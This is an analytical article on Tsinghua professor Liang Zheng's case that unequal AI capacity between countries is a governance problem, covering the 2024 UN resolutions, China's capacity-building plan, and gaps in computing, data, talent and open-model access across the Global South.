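# Liang Zheng on AI capacity building and the gap between developed and developing countries

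## Who Liang Zheng is and which measures he comments on

Liang Zheng is a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing and vice dean of its Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which studies how countries might govern artificial intelligence together. Since early 2025 he has argued, mostly in short pieces for Chinese state media, that international rules for AI can be neither fair nor effective while most countries lack the infrastructure, data and skilled people to use AI or help write the rules. He connects this argument to a United Nations resolution that China proposed in 2024, an action plan that China announced twelve weeks later, and several Chinese initiatives since then.

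He came to AI from economics. According to his I-AIIG profile page, *LIANG Zheng*, he earned a doctorate in economics from Nankai University in 2003 and spent 2012 as a Fulbright scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He studies science and technology policy, which covers how governments steer research and how new technology comes into use, and has worked on intellectual property, technical standards and the spread of corporate research across borders. He has also advised government, contributing to the research behind China's long-term national plan for science and technology and sitting on the expert group for the Sino-US Innovation Dialogue from 2015 to 2018.

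News reports give his titles inconsistently. For instance, Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* calls him director of the institute, although Xue Lan heads it as dean. Tsinghua's byline for a February 2025 article lists him as professor in the School of Public Policy and Management, vice dean of I-AIIG, director of the Center for AI Governance, and deputy director of the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy.

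The institute has ties to the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching arm. In July 2025 Liang moderated a forum in Shanghai at which the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, spoke by video. According to I-AIIG's *Forum on "Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence"* (2025), Marwala said that a newly signed memorandum between the two bodies laid the foundation for a United Nations AI centre. I-AIIG's website now has a section for a UN University hub. In July 2026 the institute co-hosted an official side event at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The next month Liang represented the institute in a series of lectures and discussions on AI ethics for more than 300 competitors from around the world.

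### Capacity building, the AI divide and the Global South

Applied to AI, the old development term "capacity building" means help that lets a country develop, use and regulate the technology itself, through infrastructure, training, data and institutions. A health ministry, for example, gains capacity if its own staff can adapt a model to local languages and records, run it on reliable machines, and judge whether it is safe, but not if it only subscribes to a foreign chatbot. In the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All*, Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI researcher who served on the UN's advisory body on AI, used the proverb about teaching people to fish. Zeng put hardware and software infrastructure first, since many poorer countries lack it, and treated home-grown talent as necessary to sustain any of it.

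The AI divide, which Chinese texts often call the intelligence gap or intelligence divide, is the gap between countries in their ability to build, use and govern AI. A country can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another. For example, it may have millions of chatbot users but no laboratory able to train a model. In the United Nations' *人工智能能力建设的创新自愿筹资备选方案* (2025), a report on voluntary ways to fund AI capacity building, the Secretary-General warned that countries without such help could become mere consumers of technology designed elsewhere, or suppliers of resources for it. More than a billion people now use AI chatbots every week, but the Global South lags far behind the Global North in adoption, according to a UN report cited in *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide* (Yang, 2026).

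"Global South" here means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific as a political group. Its members differ widely. China counts itself among them, and its officials speak of "fellow developing countries" when they offer assistance. In Liang's subject, China is therefore both one of the countries asking for a larger say and one of the two leading AI powers, with technology to share or sell.

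### The two UN resolutions of 2024

Liang's argument relies on UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, presented the draft on behalf of 18 other countries, including Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Zambia. China Daily reported in *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* that more than 140 states eventually co-sponsored it, with the United States joining at the last minute. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024.

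In the preamble, the member states note with concern that AI divides between and within countries "continue to widen", and they name a lack of digital infrastructure and skills as a fundamental obstacle in many developing countries. In the first of the fifteen numbered paragraphs that follow, they resolve to bridge the divides. Most of the other paragraphs open with "encourages" or "calls upon".

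In the resolution, the Assembly encourages governments to include AI capacity building in their national development plans and to invest in it. It encourages developed countries, and developing countries "in a position to do so" (a phrase that covers China), to offer more training, technical assistance, policy exchange, joint laboratories and technology transfer. It also asks governments to weigh the benefits and risks of open-source AI and to pay attention to the range of languages in training data. UN agencies are to give tailored help, and the UN system as a whole is to promote the meaningful participation of developing countries in AI processes. This last request is the closest the resolution comes to Liang's concern with who makes the rules.

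General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so none of these measures is binding, and the text limits them further. Technology transfer happens "on mutually agreed terms", so a company or government can decline to share. Joint laboratories are voluntary, and UN agencies act within their existing mandates and resources. The text contains no sum of money, no fund, and no target for computing power or for people trained, and it excludes military AI. Its one firm assignment is to the Secretary-General, who was to report on the particular difficulties of developing countries at the session after next, again within existing resources. The Secretary-General's 2025 report on financing responded to a request in a separate agreement, the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, and the contributions it discusses are also voluntary.

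In one paragraph, the Assembly calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. After the adoption, Fu told reporters that US sanctions did not fit that principle and urged Washington to lift them. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, he also criticised new restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, which the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June, ten days before the adoption. The United States had co-sponsored the same paragraph. Because the phrase is not binding, it was easier for the two governments to agree on it while evidently disagreeing about what it ruled out.

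The Assembly had already taken up the divide on 21 March 2024, when it adopted, also without a vote, resolution 78/265, which the United States led. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* records that members resolved to bridge AI and other digital divides "between and within countries", a phrase China's text also used three months later. More than 120 states, including China, backed the American draft. As UN DESA's *General assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* shows, the March resolution is chiefly about making AI systems "safe, secure and trustworthy" and about human rights in their design and use, and it encourages states to develop regulation. The July resolution reaffirms the March one and borrows its language on safety and rights, but is mostly about what richer countries might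 do for poorer ones. Fu called the American text "more general" and the two complementary, which seems fair. China and the United States therefore both supported narrowing the divide in 2024.

### China's 2024 capacity plan

On 25 September 2024, China and Zambia hosted a high-level meeting at UN headquarters to follow up the July resolution. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation* (2024) that representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations attended. At the meeting, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All (the 2024 capacity plan). China later had the plan circulated as a General Assembly document, which made this national proposal available to all members but did not make it UN policy.

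The plan has five aims, which Wang (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, went through in turn:

- connect AI and digital infrastructure across countries;
- apply AI in industry, farming and environmental work;
- raise public understanding of AI and train specialists;
- make data both more secure and more diverse;
- keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, with shared ways of assessing risk.

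Ten Chinese actions follow. The Foreign Ministry's full English text, which the blog post *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (2025) reprints, sets them out at some length. In brief, China offers to:

1. develop AI infrastructure and joint laboratories with other countries;
2. cooperate on building AI models and on using them in poverty reduction, health care, agriculture, education and manufacturing;
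3. apply AI to green development, climate change and biodiversity;
4. set up an international platform for capacity building, and support open-source communities;
5. run short and medium-term training programmes and share teaching materials;
6. hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025;
7. spread knowledge of AI among the public, with particular attention to the digital rights of women and children;
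8. develop language and data resources and counter discrimination in AI systems;
9. improve data infrastructure and promote fair use of global data;
10. exchange policies and methods for testing, certifying and regulating AI.

The sixth item is the only one with a number and a deadline. Only that item and the one on training programmes say the Chinese government "will" do something; in the other eight, China "is ready to". The plan includes no budget, no quantity of computing power and no list of recipient countries. Anyone checking whether China kept its word can count the workshops, but has to look for evidence of the rest project by project. Wang also proposed a "group of friends", an informal caucus of UN members, to carry the work forward. China and the UN Secretariat held the first workshop in Shanghai before the plan existed, within two months of the resolution, with nearly 40 countries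 taking part. The second opened at Liang's university in May 2025.

The blog post that reprints the plan describes it as a design for an international system with China at its core. The plan's list of actions supports this interpretation, since China is the organiser or a partner in every one. The plan also mentions North-South, South-South and triangular cooperation but not cooperation among rich countries. This is weak evidence, because the same three terms appear in the first paragraph of the UN resolution, which the United States co-sponsored.

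### What Liang has said, and where

Liang's known statements on these measures are few and brief. The list begins a little earlier, with an interview on regulation inside China.

- March 2024, CGTN, the international channel of China's state broadcaster: an interview, CGTN's *中国在人工智能监管领域的探索与实践* (2024), on how China regulates AI.
- 6 February 2025, China Daily: a signed article, "China shaping AI governance mechanism". Tsinghua reprinted it a week later with a Chinese summary, as Liang (2025), in *中国正在塑造人工智能治理机制*.
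- 27 July 2025, Global Times (2025): a quoted remark, the day after China issued its Global AI Governance Action Plan (the 2025 governance plan, a broader document than the 2024 capacity plan).
- 15 August 2025, Xinhua, the state news agency: a signed column on the 2025 governance plan, which LINE Today carried. It includes a count of the plan's vocabulary, with "global" appearing 20 times and "international" 16.
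- 26 September 2025, China Daily: an interview on China's AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, printed as continuous prose in China Daily's *AI+ initiative a blueprint for international cooperation* (2025).
- 3 October 2025, CGTN: remarks on a television programme about China's Global Governance Initiative, reported in CGTN's *Expert* (2025).
- April 2026: quoted remarks on an AI governance initiative from 16 Chinese scientific associations, which Jiang (2026), in *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework*, dates to 14 April. Digital Watch has him pointing to widening capability gaps between countries, and the China Association for Science and Technology has him saying that China gives equal emphasis to development and security.

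Liang did not write two other China Daily articles on the same theme that are easy to mistake for his: a September 2024 article on the UN resolution and a March 2026 article by Wang Jiangping.

Most of these outlets belong to the Chinese state, and Liang often uses the government's own phrases. In the February 2025 article he writes of China's commitment to "a shared destiny for mankind", close to the words with which Wang Yi had ended his speech at the UN. In the September 2025 interview he goes through the priorities of the AI+ initiative one by one and endorses each. He does not criticize a Chinese measure in either piece. He attributes some of the strongest lines to China rather than stating them as his own view, as when he writes in the February article that China "stresses that the failure to achieve development constitutes the greatest insecurity". He plainly agrees, but such sentences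 tell a reader little about how he would defend the policy to someone who did not support it.

The February 2025 article is still the best guide to Liang's thinking, because in it he describes the problem before he turns to Chinese policy. He writes that many countries of the Global South are short of infrastructure, technical resources and talent. The UN resolution's preamble lists much the same shortages, but Liang counts them as one of three obstacles to an international system for governing AI. The other two are Western "exclusive circles" and competition between countries over standards.

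## Why he treats unequal capacity as a governance problem

Liang (2025), in *China shaping AI governance mechanism*, starts with the dangers of AI and turns to the Global South only halfway through. His opening examples are deepfakes, fraud and autonomous weapons. He then says that large models are becoming more autonomous while their capabilities grow exponentially, and that AI could advance faster than regulation, with catastrophic results. He presents help for poorer countries as part of the remedy, so he has to show that it would make AI easier to control, not only that it would be fair.

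His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI's risks cross borders, so no country can manage them alone. He states this outright.
2. Countries therefore need a coordinated framework, and soon. He states this too.
3. The framework has to be open, fair and effective. He implies as much when he complains that present arrangements lack all three qualities.
4. Three obstacles stand in the way: Western "exclusive circles", shortages in the Global South, and rivalry over standards. He states all three.
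5. A country that lacks AI capacity cannot take a real part in making the rules. He does not say this, and the reader has to supply it.
6. Governance must meet countries' development needs as well as contain risks. He states this, but as something China recognises.
7. Capacity building is therefore part of governance. He comes close to stating this when he says why China supports it.

The argument depends mostly on step 5. Liang says that shortages leave countries of the Global South more exposed to the social and economic disruption that AI causes, and likely to fall behind in a global race. Neither consequence involves making rules. He says many countries cannot join the discussion because of the exclusive circles, and does not mention a lack of engineers.

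A reader can fill the gap in at least two ways. First, a ministry whose staff have never tested a model can vote on a testing standard, but will struggle to draft one or notice when a clause favours the companies that proposed it. Second, a government without inspectors cannot enforce the rules it has signed. Both points are plausible and justify training negotiators, engineers and regulators, but they are much weaker grounds for saying that every country needs its own data centres.

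Liang may have taken the link from official policy. Xiao Qian, also a vice dean at I-AIIG, quotes a sentence from China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative in *AI全球治理,应追求“两翼齐飞”*, an opinion piece on the 2024 UN resolution. In that sentence, China calls for more representation and voice for developing countries, and then for aid to close the gaps in AI and in the capacity to govern it, but does not explain how one leads to the other.

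### Development as a kind of security

Liang connects risk to development aid through China's position that failure to develop is "the greatest insecurity". He gives this as the reason for China's support for UN capacity-building initiatives and for its 2024 capacity plan. The English article does not name the 2024 UN resolution, but the Chinese summary that Tsinghua, his university, published with it does. The summary also states the position more bluntly, quoting it as the slogan 不发展就是最大的不安全 ("not developing is the greatest insecurity").

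The slogan makes more sense in Chinese. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and that the balance between security and development is one of Xi Jinping's core messages. In Chinese, a country with no AI industry and an AI system that nobody can control are both cases of 不安全 (being unsafe or insecure), so a writer can rank one above the other without seeming to change the subject, whereas to an English reader they look like unrelated problems.

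Still, using the same word for two problems does not show that solving one helps with the other. A country that puts AI into its banks and hospitals has more to lose when the systems fail. In CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies describes security and development in Chinese AI policy as "at once reinforcing and competing", but the slogan leaves out the competition between them.

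"Greatest" is also hard to defend. For a country whose clinics have no doctors, doing without useful technology may well be the greater danger. But Liang's own opening pages describe a worse danger for the world as a whole, that of AI "spiraling out of human control". The Chinese government takes a more modest position in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), where it asks countries to give development and security equal weight. That would be enough for Liang, who only needs to show that underdevelopment is an insecurity that governance cannot ignore.

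### The April 2026 initiative

Fourteen months later, Liang returned to the modest version, with equal emphasis on the two, when he commented on the initiative that the 16 Chinese scientific societies issued on 13 April 2026. In Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026), he also said that scientific groups have a responsibility to build consensus, define boundaries and offer solutions.

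Liang comes closest to saying that unequal capacity obstructs rule-making in other remarks, which Digital Watch and CADE both report. According to Digital Watch, he named three problems: capability gaps are widening, governance lags behind the technology, and consensus is hard to build. CADE's *Chinese science organisations release global AI governance initiative* reports that he pointed to differences in capability as a factor that complicates coordination. However, only CADE's paraphrase makes the gap a cause, and "complicates coordination" is much weaker than "prevents participation".

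The societies themselves are more explicit in the *Initiative of the Global Science and Technology Society on AI Governance* (2026). They affirm every country's right to take part equally in AI research and governance, and want developing countries' demands better reflected in "data access, talent cultivation, and rule-making". They propose joint research, shared training and common platforms to improve those countries' "AI research and governance capabilities". They also want an international AI governance body within the UN framework. They oppose "exclusive 'small circles'" and academic barriers, perhaps with a recent dispute in mind. In late March, Xinhua reports, several Chinese scientific groups had announced a boycott of a leading AI conference that cited a US sanctions list in barring some Chinese scholars from submitting papers.

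The clauses on loss of control come under a separate heading, where the societies call safety the baseline requirement for AI research and say that AI must always remain under human control. Besides everyday harms such as disinformation and privacy leaks, they list "AI loss of control, self-replication, and autonomous escape" as potential systemic risks, and they propose joint monitoring and early-warning systems. They do not say how helping developing countries would reduce those risks. Making safety a baseline also fits poorly with the slogan about development, since a developer has to meet a baseline before anything else counts.

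### Who has been shut out, and of what

Liang had complained about exclusive circles before the 2025 article. In his March 2024 interview with CGTN, he said that the United States and some other Western countries were excluding others from AI development "in the name of so-called security and value". The record since 2023 partly supports his claim.

The evidence offers little support for his view of the summits. The British government invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite fierce opposition. China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke at the opening session, and China signed the summit declaration along with the United States. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the Chinese delegation asked for more representation for developing countries.

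On the second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of "like-minded" governments, and Britain did not list China among them. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Wu had attended, according to his ministry, but did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. Governments and companies at the meeting agreed to cooperate on testing new models before release, and China did not join them. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said that for some sessions "it might not be appropriate for China to join". But according to Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, the ministry declined to say why China did not agree to the testing proposal, so Beijing may have had a choice.

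For Liang, the clearest case is the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Ten members founded the network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some Chinese experts joined the San Francisco meetings, but China was not a member. DigiChina concludes that the true reason is unclear. The possible reasons it gives include that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners and that China had been slow to set up its own institute.

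China removed the second reason within three months. In February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit, a group of Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as the country's counterpart to the safety institutes. Liang's institute co-hosted the launch, five days after his article appeared. The network has since changed its name, but UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists the same ten members. That year the members finished their first guidance on how outside evaluators should test AI systems, covering how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out what a model can do. Technical rules often begin as guidance of this kind, and China had no formal part in it.

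Ideology may not be the whole explanation, though. India announced a safety institute in January 2025 and is not on the list either, so the network may have just stopped growing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) also promised in its mission statement to share information and tools with countries "at all levels of development", so that more of them could contribute to safety research.

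The membership list is also a problem for step 5. China has far more AI capacity than Kenya, yet Kenya has a seat and China does not, so capacity neither guarantees a seat nor is required for one. Liang could reasonably answer that a seat brings little influence without the staff and machines to run tests, but he would need evidence of how much influence members such as Kenya have had.

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the first in the series to be held in the Global South. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations behind the final declaration, including the United States and China. The declaration contained no concrete commitments. Many participants had hoped that middle powers might find a way to shape AI themselves, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit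 closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that some left with mixed feelings. At Tsinghua, Xiao Qian devoted a podcast episode, Tsinghua CISS's *Global South, Middle Powers, and the Emerging Order of AI Governance* (2026), to whether these countries help write the rules or are "merely limited participants within a predetermined agenda". Liang's phrase "exclusive circles" is wrong as a description of the summits themselves, but he has a stronger case if he means that little is decided at the open meetings and the technical work is done at the smaller ones.

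### Whether a deal among a few states would be enough

Only a handful of companies can train the most capable AI models, and most of them are American or Chinese. If the worst thing AI could do were to escape human control or help someone build a weapon that kills millions, the United States and China could agree on limits between themselves, and whether Zambia had trained engineers would make little difference to the outcome.

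Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison proposed something like this in 2023. In *Fears over AI dangers are hindering the chance to create a better future*, Dong recalls the hope that the United States and China would agree on AI arms control, or at least on keeping AI out of nuclear command. They did reach an understanding on nuclear command, and they didn't need any other country's approval. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Xi Jinping publicly agreed, at a meeting with Joe Biden in November 2024, that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

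Some of Liang's own remarks support this objection. In the CGTN interview he described large models as a "black box" that might act against human beings, and asked why countries that managed to agree on nuclear arms control during the Cold War could not do the same for AI. He added that AI resembles climate change in that nobody can solve the problem without China. This is a good argument for including China, but not for including countries without advanced AI, and the best-known Cold War limits on missiles were deals between two governments. He would do better to cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which needed many signatories and promised those without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear technology.

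The best reply draws on material from CnAISDA rather than Liang. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reprints part of a document that the association shared at its Paris launch. Its members want the international community to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", and they urge leading AI countries to help others build platforms for safety testing. They list the two requests separately, but the first is a reason for the second. A model can do harm wherever someone runs it, and once copies are in circulation, the governments that oversaw its training can no longer recall them, so each country needs people who can recognise a dangerous model and stop others from using it.

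The reply is strongest for open models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and adapt. Many of the leading developers of such models are Chinese. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who announced CnAISDA in Paris, has defended open models, arguing that openness makes faults easier to find, while granting that the models may be easier to misuse. According to Singer and colleagues, she also wants the great AI powers to cooperate with one another on catastrophic risks. Fu, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, cites the 2024 UN resolution approvingly. These positions are consistent, because a deal between the leading powers could limit what their companies train and release, but other countries would still have to manage the models already in circulation.

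Lesser harms are another reason to spread capacity. Liang's list of dangers includes fraud, which a treaty between two governments would do little to prevent. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), on the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), reports that Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, called for AI to be used against online scams and human trafficking. He also welcomed China into a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, go further and argue that spending on safety helps emerging economies develop.

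This supports a narrower programme than the one Liang endorses. To stop a dangerous model or investigate a fraud, a country needs people who can test systems, a regulator with legal powers, and contacts abroad. The 2024 capacity plan also includes help with using AI in farming and manufacturing, which a country does not need for those tasks. Liang has to rely on the claim that development is itself a form of security to justify that help.

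## Computing, data and talent

In his February 2025 article, Liang briefly lists the Global South's shortages as infrastructure, technical resources and talent. Seven months later, in an interview on China's AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, he added data. He gave no figures either time, so estimates of each gap have to come from others, who have measured computing power far better than language data or talent.

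### Computing power

Only 32 countries host data centres built for AI, and Africa and Latin America together hold 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026). New construction will not close this gap soon, because about three quarters of the data-centre capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the United States.

Counts of data centres are easier to find but a worse guide, because a room of office servers and a hall full of AI chips each count as one. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, reports about 260 data centres in all of Africa, 296 in India, 369 in China and more than 4,400 in the United States, though it also cites another source that puts the American total at over 5,400. On this count alone, India looks nearly level with China.

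How much computing a country needs depends on what it wants to do. A November 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body, gives rough thresholds. Training a large general-purpose model takes a cluster of some ten thousand high-end chips, with a capacity on the order of 1,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). Running a finished model takes a centre about a tenth of that size, as does training a small model or fine-tuning one (training it a little further on one's own data). China Daily (2026) puts China's total at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, enough for nearly 16,000 of these smaller centres. A country that only wants to adapt existing models for its clinics and schools is therefore much closer to having enough computing than the 3% figure suggests.

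Liang's institute, I-AIIG, proposes a remedy in the title of a 2025 research report, *Advancing Inclusive Global AI Development through Jointly Built and Shared AI Infrastructure*. I-AIIG lists no author for the report, so the proposal should be attributed to the institute rather than to Liang. Some countries already have shared facilities. Brookings describes South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing, a public facility that gives computing time to researchers across southern Africa. India's government pays for a pool of about 18,000 AI chips and subsidises access for start-ups and universities.

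Sharing lowers the cost for each user, but the centre still needs a site with reliable electricity, cooling and engineers. Nigeria has the second-most data centres in Africa, and Cai and Guan put building costs there at up to $15 million per megawatt. Demand may also fall short. The Chinese academy found that use varies widely among China's own AI centres, and that those built by local governments or state-owned investors could deliver more than they do. A donor that builds a centre in a country with few AI companies also risks low demand.

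A ministry that relies on computers abroad may also lose some control over its records, because they may fall under another country's law. The World Economic Forum (2026) expects that legal clarity, sound data management and technical assurances will determine whether shared infrastructure includes more countries or makes them dependent.

Liang (2025) pointed to a different barrier, US export controls on AI computing. In *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, his August column for Xinhua, he contrasted China's 2025 governance plan with a White House plan that called for stronger enforcement of these controls. They matter to a government that has the money and the electricity but cannot get the chips. Rwanda has three data centres, and about a third of its people use the internet, so it would still face most of its difficulties if Washington lifted every control.

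### Data and language

In the China Daily interview, Liang says that many AI systems learn from English-language data and that this creates "imbalances in representation". He raises this as a matter of protecting culture. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raise a more practical concern in *Research on the Evolutionary Dynamics of the Global AI Divide*. They say that people who use under-represented languages may get weaker answers, with more mistakes in technical vocabulary and more invented facts.

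They distinguish a lack of data from a bias in how models interpret the data they have. For example, a model may have been trained on too little Hausa to process a patient's description of a fever, or it may process the Hausa correctly but sort the answer into categories that came from hospitals in rich countries. More text would help with the first problem, but fixing the second requires local doctors who can test and correct the model, so it is partly a shortage of people.

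Neither Liang nor Fang and colleagues quantify the loss they describe. A simple test would be to ask one model the same medical questions in English and in Hausa and compare the scores. Without such scores for its own languages, a government cannot tell whether it needs a new data set or only a newer model.

As a remedy, Liang endorses the 2025 governance plan's call for countries to create high-quality data sets together. Another approach is to build small models for a few languages. InkubaLM, one such model from South Africa, covers Swahili, isiXhosa, Yoruba, Hausa and Zulu, among others. According to Brookings, it focuses on particular language tasks and gives up general ability for efficiency, which suits countries with little computing power.

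Both approaches need data, and people who are offline produce very little of it. Cai and Guan report that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 27% in low-income countries. Low-income countries lack data partly because they lack cables, phones and electricity, which agreements on data sets will not provide.

Data ownership is the other difficulty. Much of the data that developing countries generate is processed abroad because they lack the computers to do it. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, whom Yang interviewed, warned that data may come from the South while the gains stay in the North. A joint data set could repeat that pattern if the partner with the computers gets the most use from it. Some Māori communities in New Zealand have refused to join projects to add under-represented languages to AI because they distrust what technology companies would do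 with indigenous knowledge, and they are drawing up their own terms for the use of their data. Liang does not discuss ownership in either piece, although a government would have to settle it before handing over its medical records.

### Skilled people

Liang makes his strongest claim about talent. In the interview he calls human expertise "the decisive factor in AI advancement", notes that it is unevenly spread, and asks for more international cooperation on training and knowledge exchange.

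The available figures are patchy, but they all suggest that developing countries lag behind. Cai and Guan cite a density of 109.5 AI researchers per 100,000 people in Singapore. Ghana hopes to train 10,000 senior AI researchers by 2035. In a country of roughly 35 million people, that would be fewer than 30 per 100,000, about a quarter of Singapore's present level, though the two definitions of a researcher may differ. Basic skills are also scarce. Brookings reports that only 9% of people aged 15 to 24 across 15 African countries have basic computer skills. It also cites Microsoft's estimate that 24.7% of the working-age population in the Global North used AI tools in late 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South.

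Fang and colleagues argue that AI specialists move to where the computing power is. The machines, capital and laboratories in rich countries and a few technology hubs attract the best people, while many developing countries get low-paid work labelling data and moderating content. If that is right, developing countries that offer only training may mostly supply engineers to other countries. Ghana is at least trying to give people a reason to stay, with a strategy that pairs training with a $250 million national AI development centre.

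This makes it harder to call talent "decisive". Liang could answer that machines are useless without people, and the Chinese academy's report partly supports him by recommending that AI centres strengthen technical services such as data processing. But the same argument would make electricity the decisive factor. Each input is of little use without the others, so a programme that supplies only one will probably have disappointing results.

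His list also leaves out institutions, including the regulators that his argument about governance depends on. In July 2026 his institute's dean, Xue Lan, presented a draft World AI Capacity Index covering 92 countries. According to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), the index defines capacity as the ability to turn computing, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value.

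Neither list includes money. WITSA (2026), a technology-industry alliance, finds that the formation of AI companies, and the capital behind it, is the scarcest ingredient. Economies average 30.6 on that part of its index and 62.8 on data. The two scores rest on different indicators, so they do not prove that data is plentiful, least of all in Hausa. Cai and Guan report that the United States received about 83% of the world's private AI investment in 2025. China received under 4% but was still one of the two leading producers of notable models, so private investment cannot be the only factor.

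### What a free model leaves out

Open models look like a way around all these shortages. A health ministry that wants an AI assistant for rural nurses, for example, could download a free model and avoid the largest expense, training one from scratch.

Cai and Guan write that "free to download is emphatically not free to use." The ministry still needs machines to run a model. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the largest open model yet. At one byte per parameter, it would fill 2,800 gigabytes of memory, far more than one AI chip holds, so the ministry would do better with a much smaller model. The ministry also needs examples of nurses' notes and patients' questions in local languages, and permission to use them. It needs staff to fine-tune the model, notice when it gives bad advice,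 and replace it when a better one appears.

They add that most models marketed as "open source" are only partly open. The developer releases the parameters but keeps the training data private, so the ministry cannot check which medical texts the model learned from. Licences also differ. Meta's Llama restricts commercial services with more than 700 million monthly users, which will not affect a health ministry, but the terms for Alibaba's Qwen vary by version and have to be checked.

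The ministry does gain control. It can keep patients' records on its own machines, and no foreign company can withdraw the model or change it overnight. Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin, also of Fudan, describe open source combined with local deployment as China's model of capacity building. CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community at the BRICS summit in September 2026.

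Liang is more guarded. On 17 April 2026 he spoke at an online conference that his institute held with a Barcelona research centre. According to I-AIIG's *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026), he said that open-source development can promote inclusive innovation and global collaboration but also requires stronger governance capacities. The institute's paraphrase does not make clear whether he meant the capacities of the country that downloads a model or of the country where a company releases it.

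If he meant the country that downloads the model, the health ministry example shows why he is right, since someone has to judge whether the nurses' assistant is safe. But that does little to address the worry that open release spreads dangerous abilities. A company that offers its model only through its own service can refuse a request for help with a weapon, watch for repeated attempts and close the account. It can do none of this once the user has a copy, and good regulators in many countries would not stop someone in another country from misusing it.

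To guard against that danger, governance has to begin with the developer, who can test a model before release and withhold it if it fails. Liang mentions the 2025 governance plan's proposal for a global compliance system for open-source AI, which might include a duty to test, but he does not say what the system would require.

The conflict between access and safety may be milder in practice than it looks, because the models that a poor country's ministry can afford to run are mostly not the ones that cause the most alarm. Developers could release small models freely and hold back the most capable ones until they had tested them. But abilities that need a huge model today may fit into a small one in a few years, so someone would have to keep revising which models can be released freely.

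### One Global South or several

Liang usually speaks of the Global South as a group with common shortages. Cai and Guan think this hides too many differences between its members. They sort them into four types by what each country can do and what its government wants from AI policy. Most African Union members put development first. Southeast Asian countries balance competing foreign rules through flexible regional guidelines. India, Brazil and the Gulf states want to shape rules of their own, while many small states, such as the Pacific islands, mostly adopt rules written elsewhere.

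Some of their figures show how wide the range is. The readiness ranks come from the consultancy Oxford Insights' index of 195 governments.

| Country | Type | AI readiness rank | Internet users | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Development first | 74 | 32% | 3 |
| Nigeria | Development first | 70 | 41% | 28 |
| Indonesia | Balances foreign rules | 46 | 73% | 198 |
| India | Shapes its own rules | 27 | 65% | 296 |
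| United Arab Emirates | Shapes its own rules | 19 | 100% | 57 |
| Mexico | Shapes its own rules | 77 | 83% | 65 |
| Uruguay | Adopts outside rules | 55 | 92% | 10 |

Cai and Guan's country types are questionable. They say that countries which adopt outside rules have the weakest capability, yet Uruguay, one of these countries, ranks well above Mexico, which they place among the most capable. But their main point doesn't depend on the types. No single package of aid would suit both the United Arab Emirates, which has universal internet access and money to spend on AI, and Rwanda, which needs connections and electricity before it can make much use of AI.

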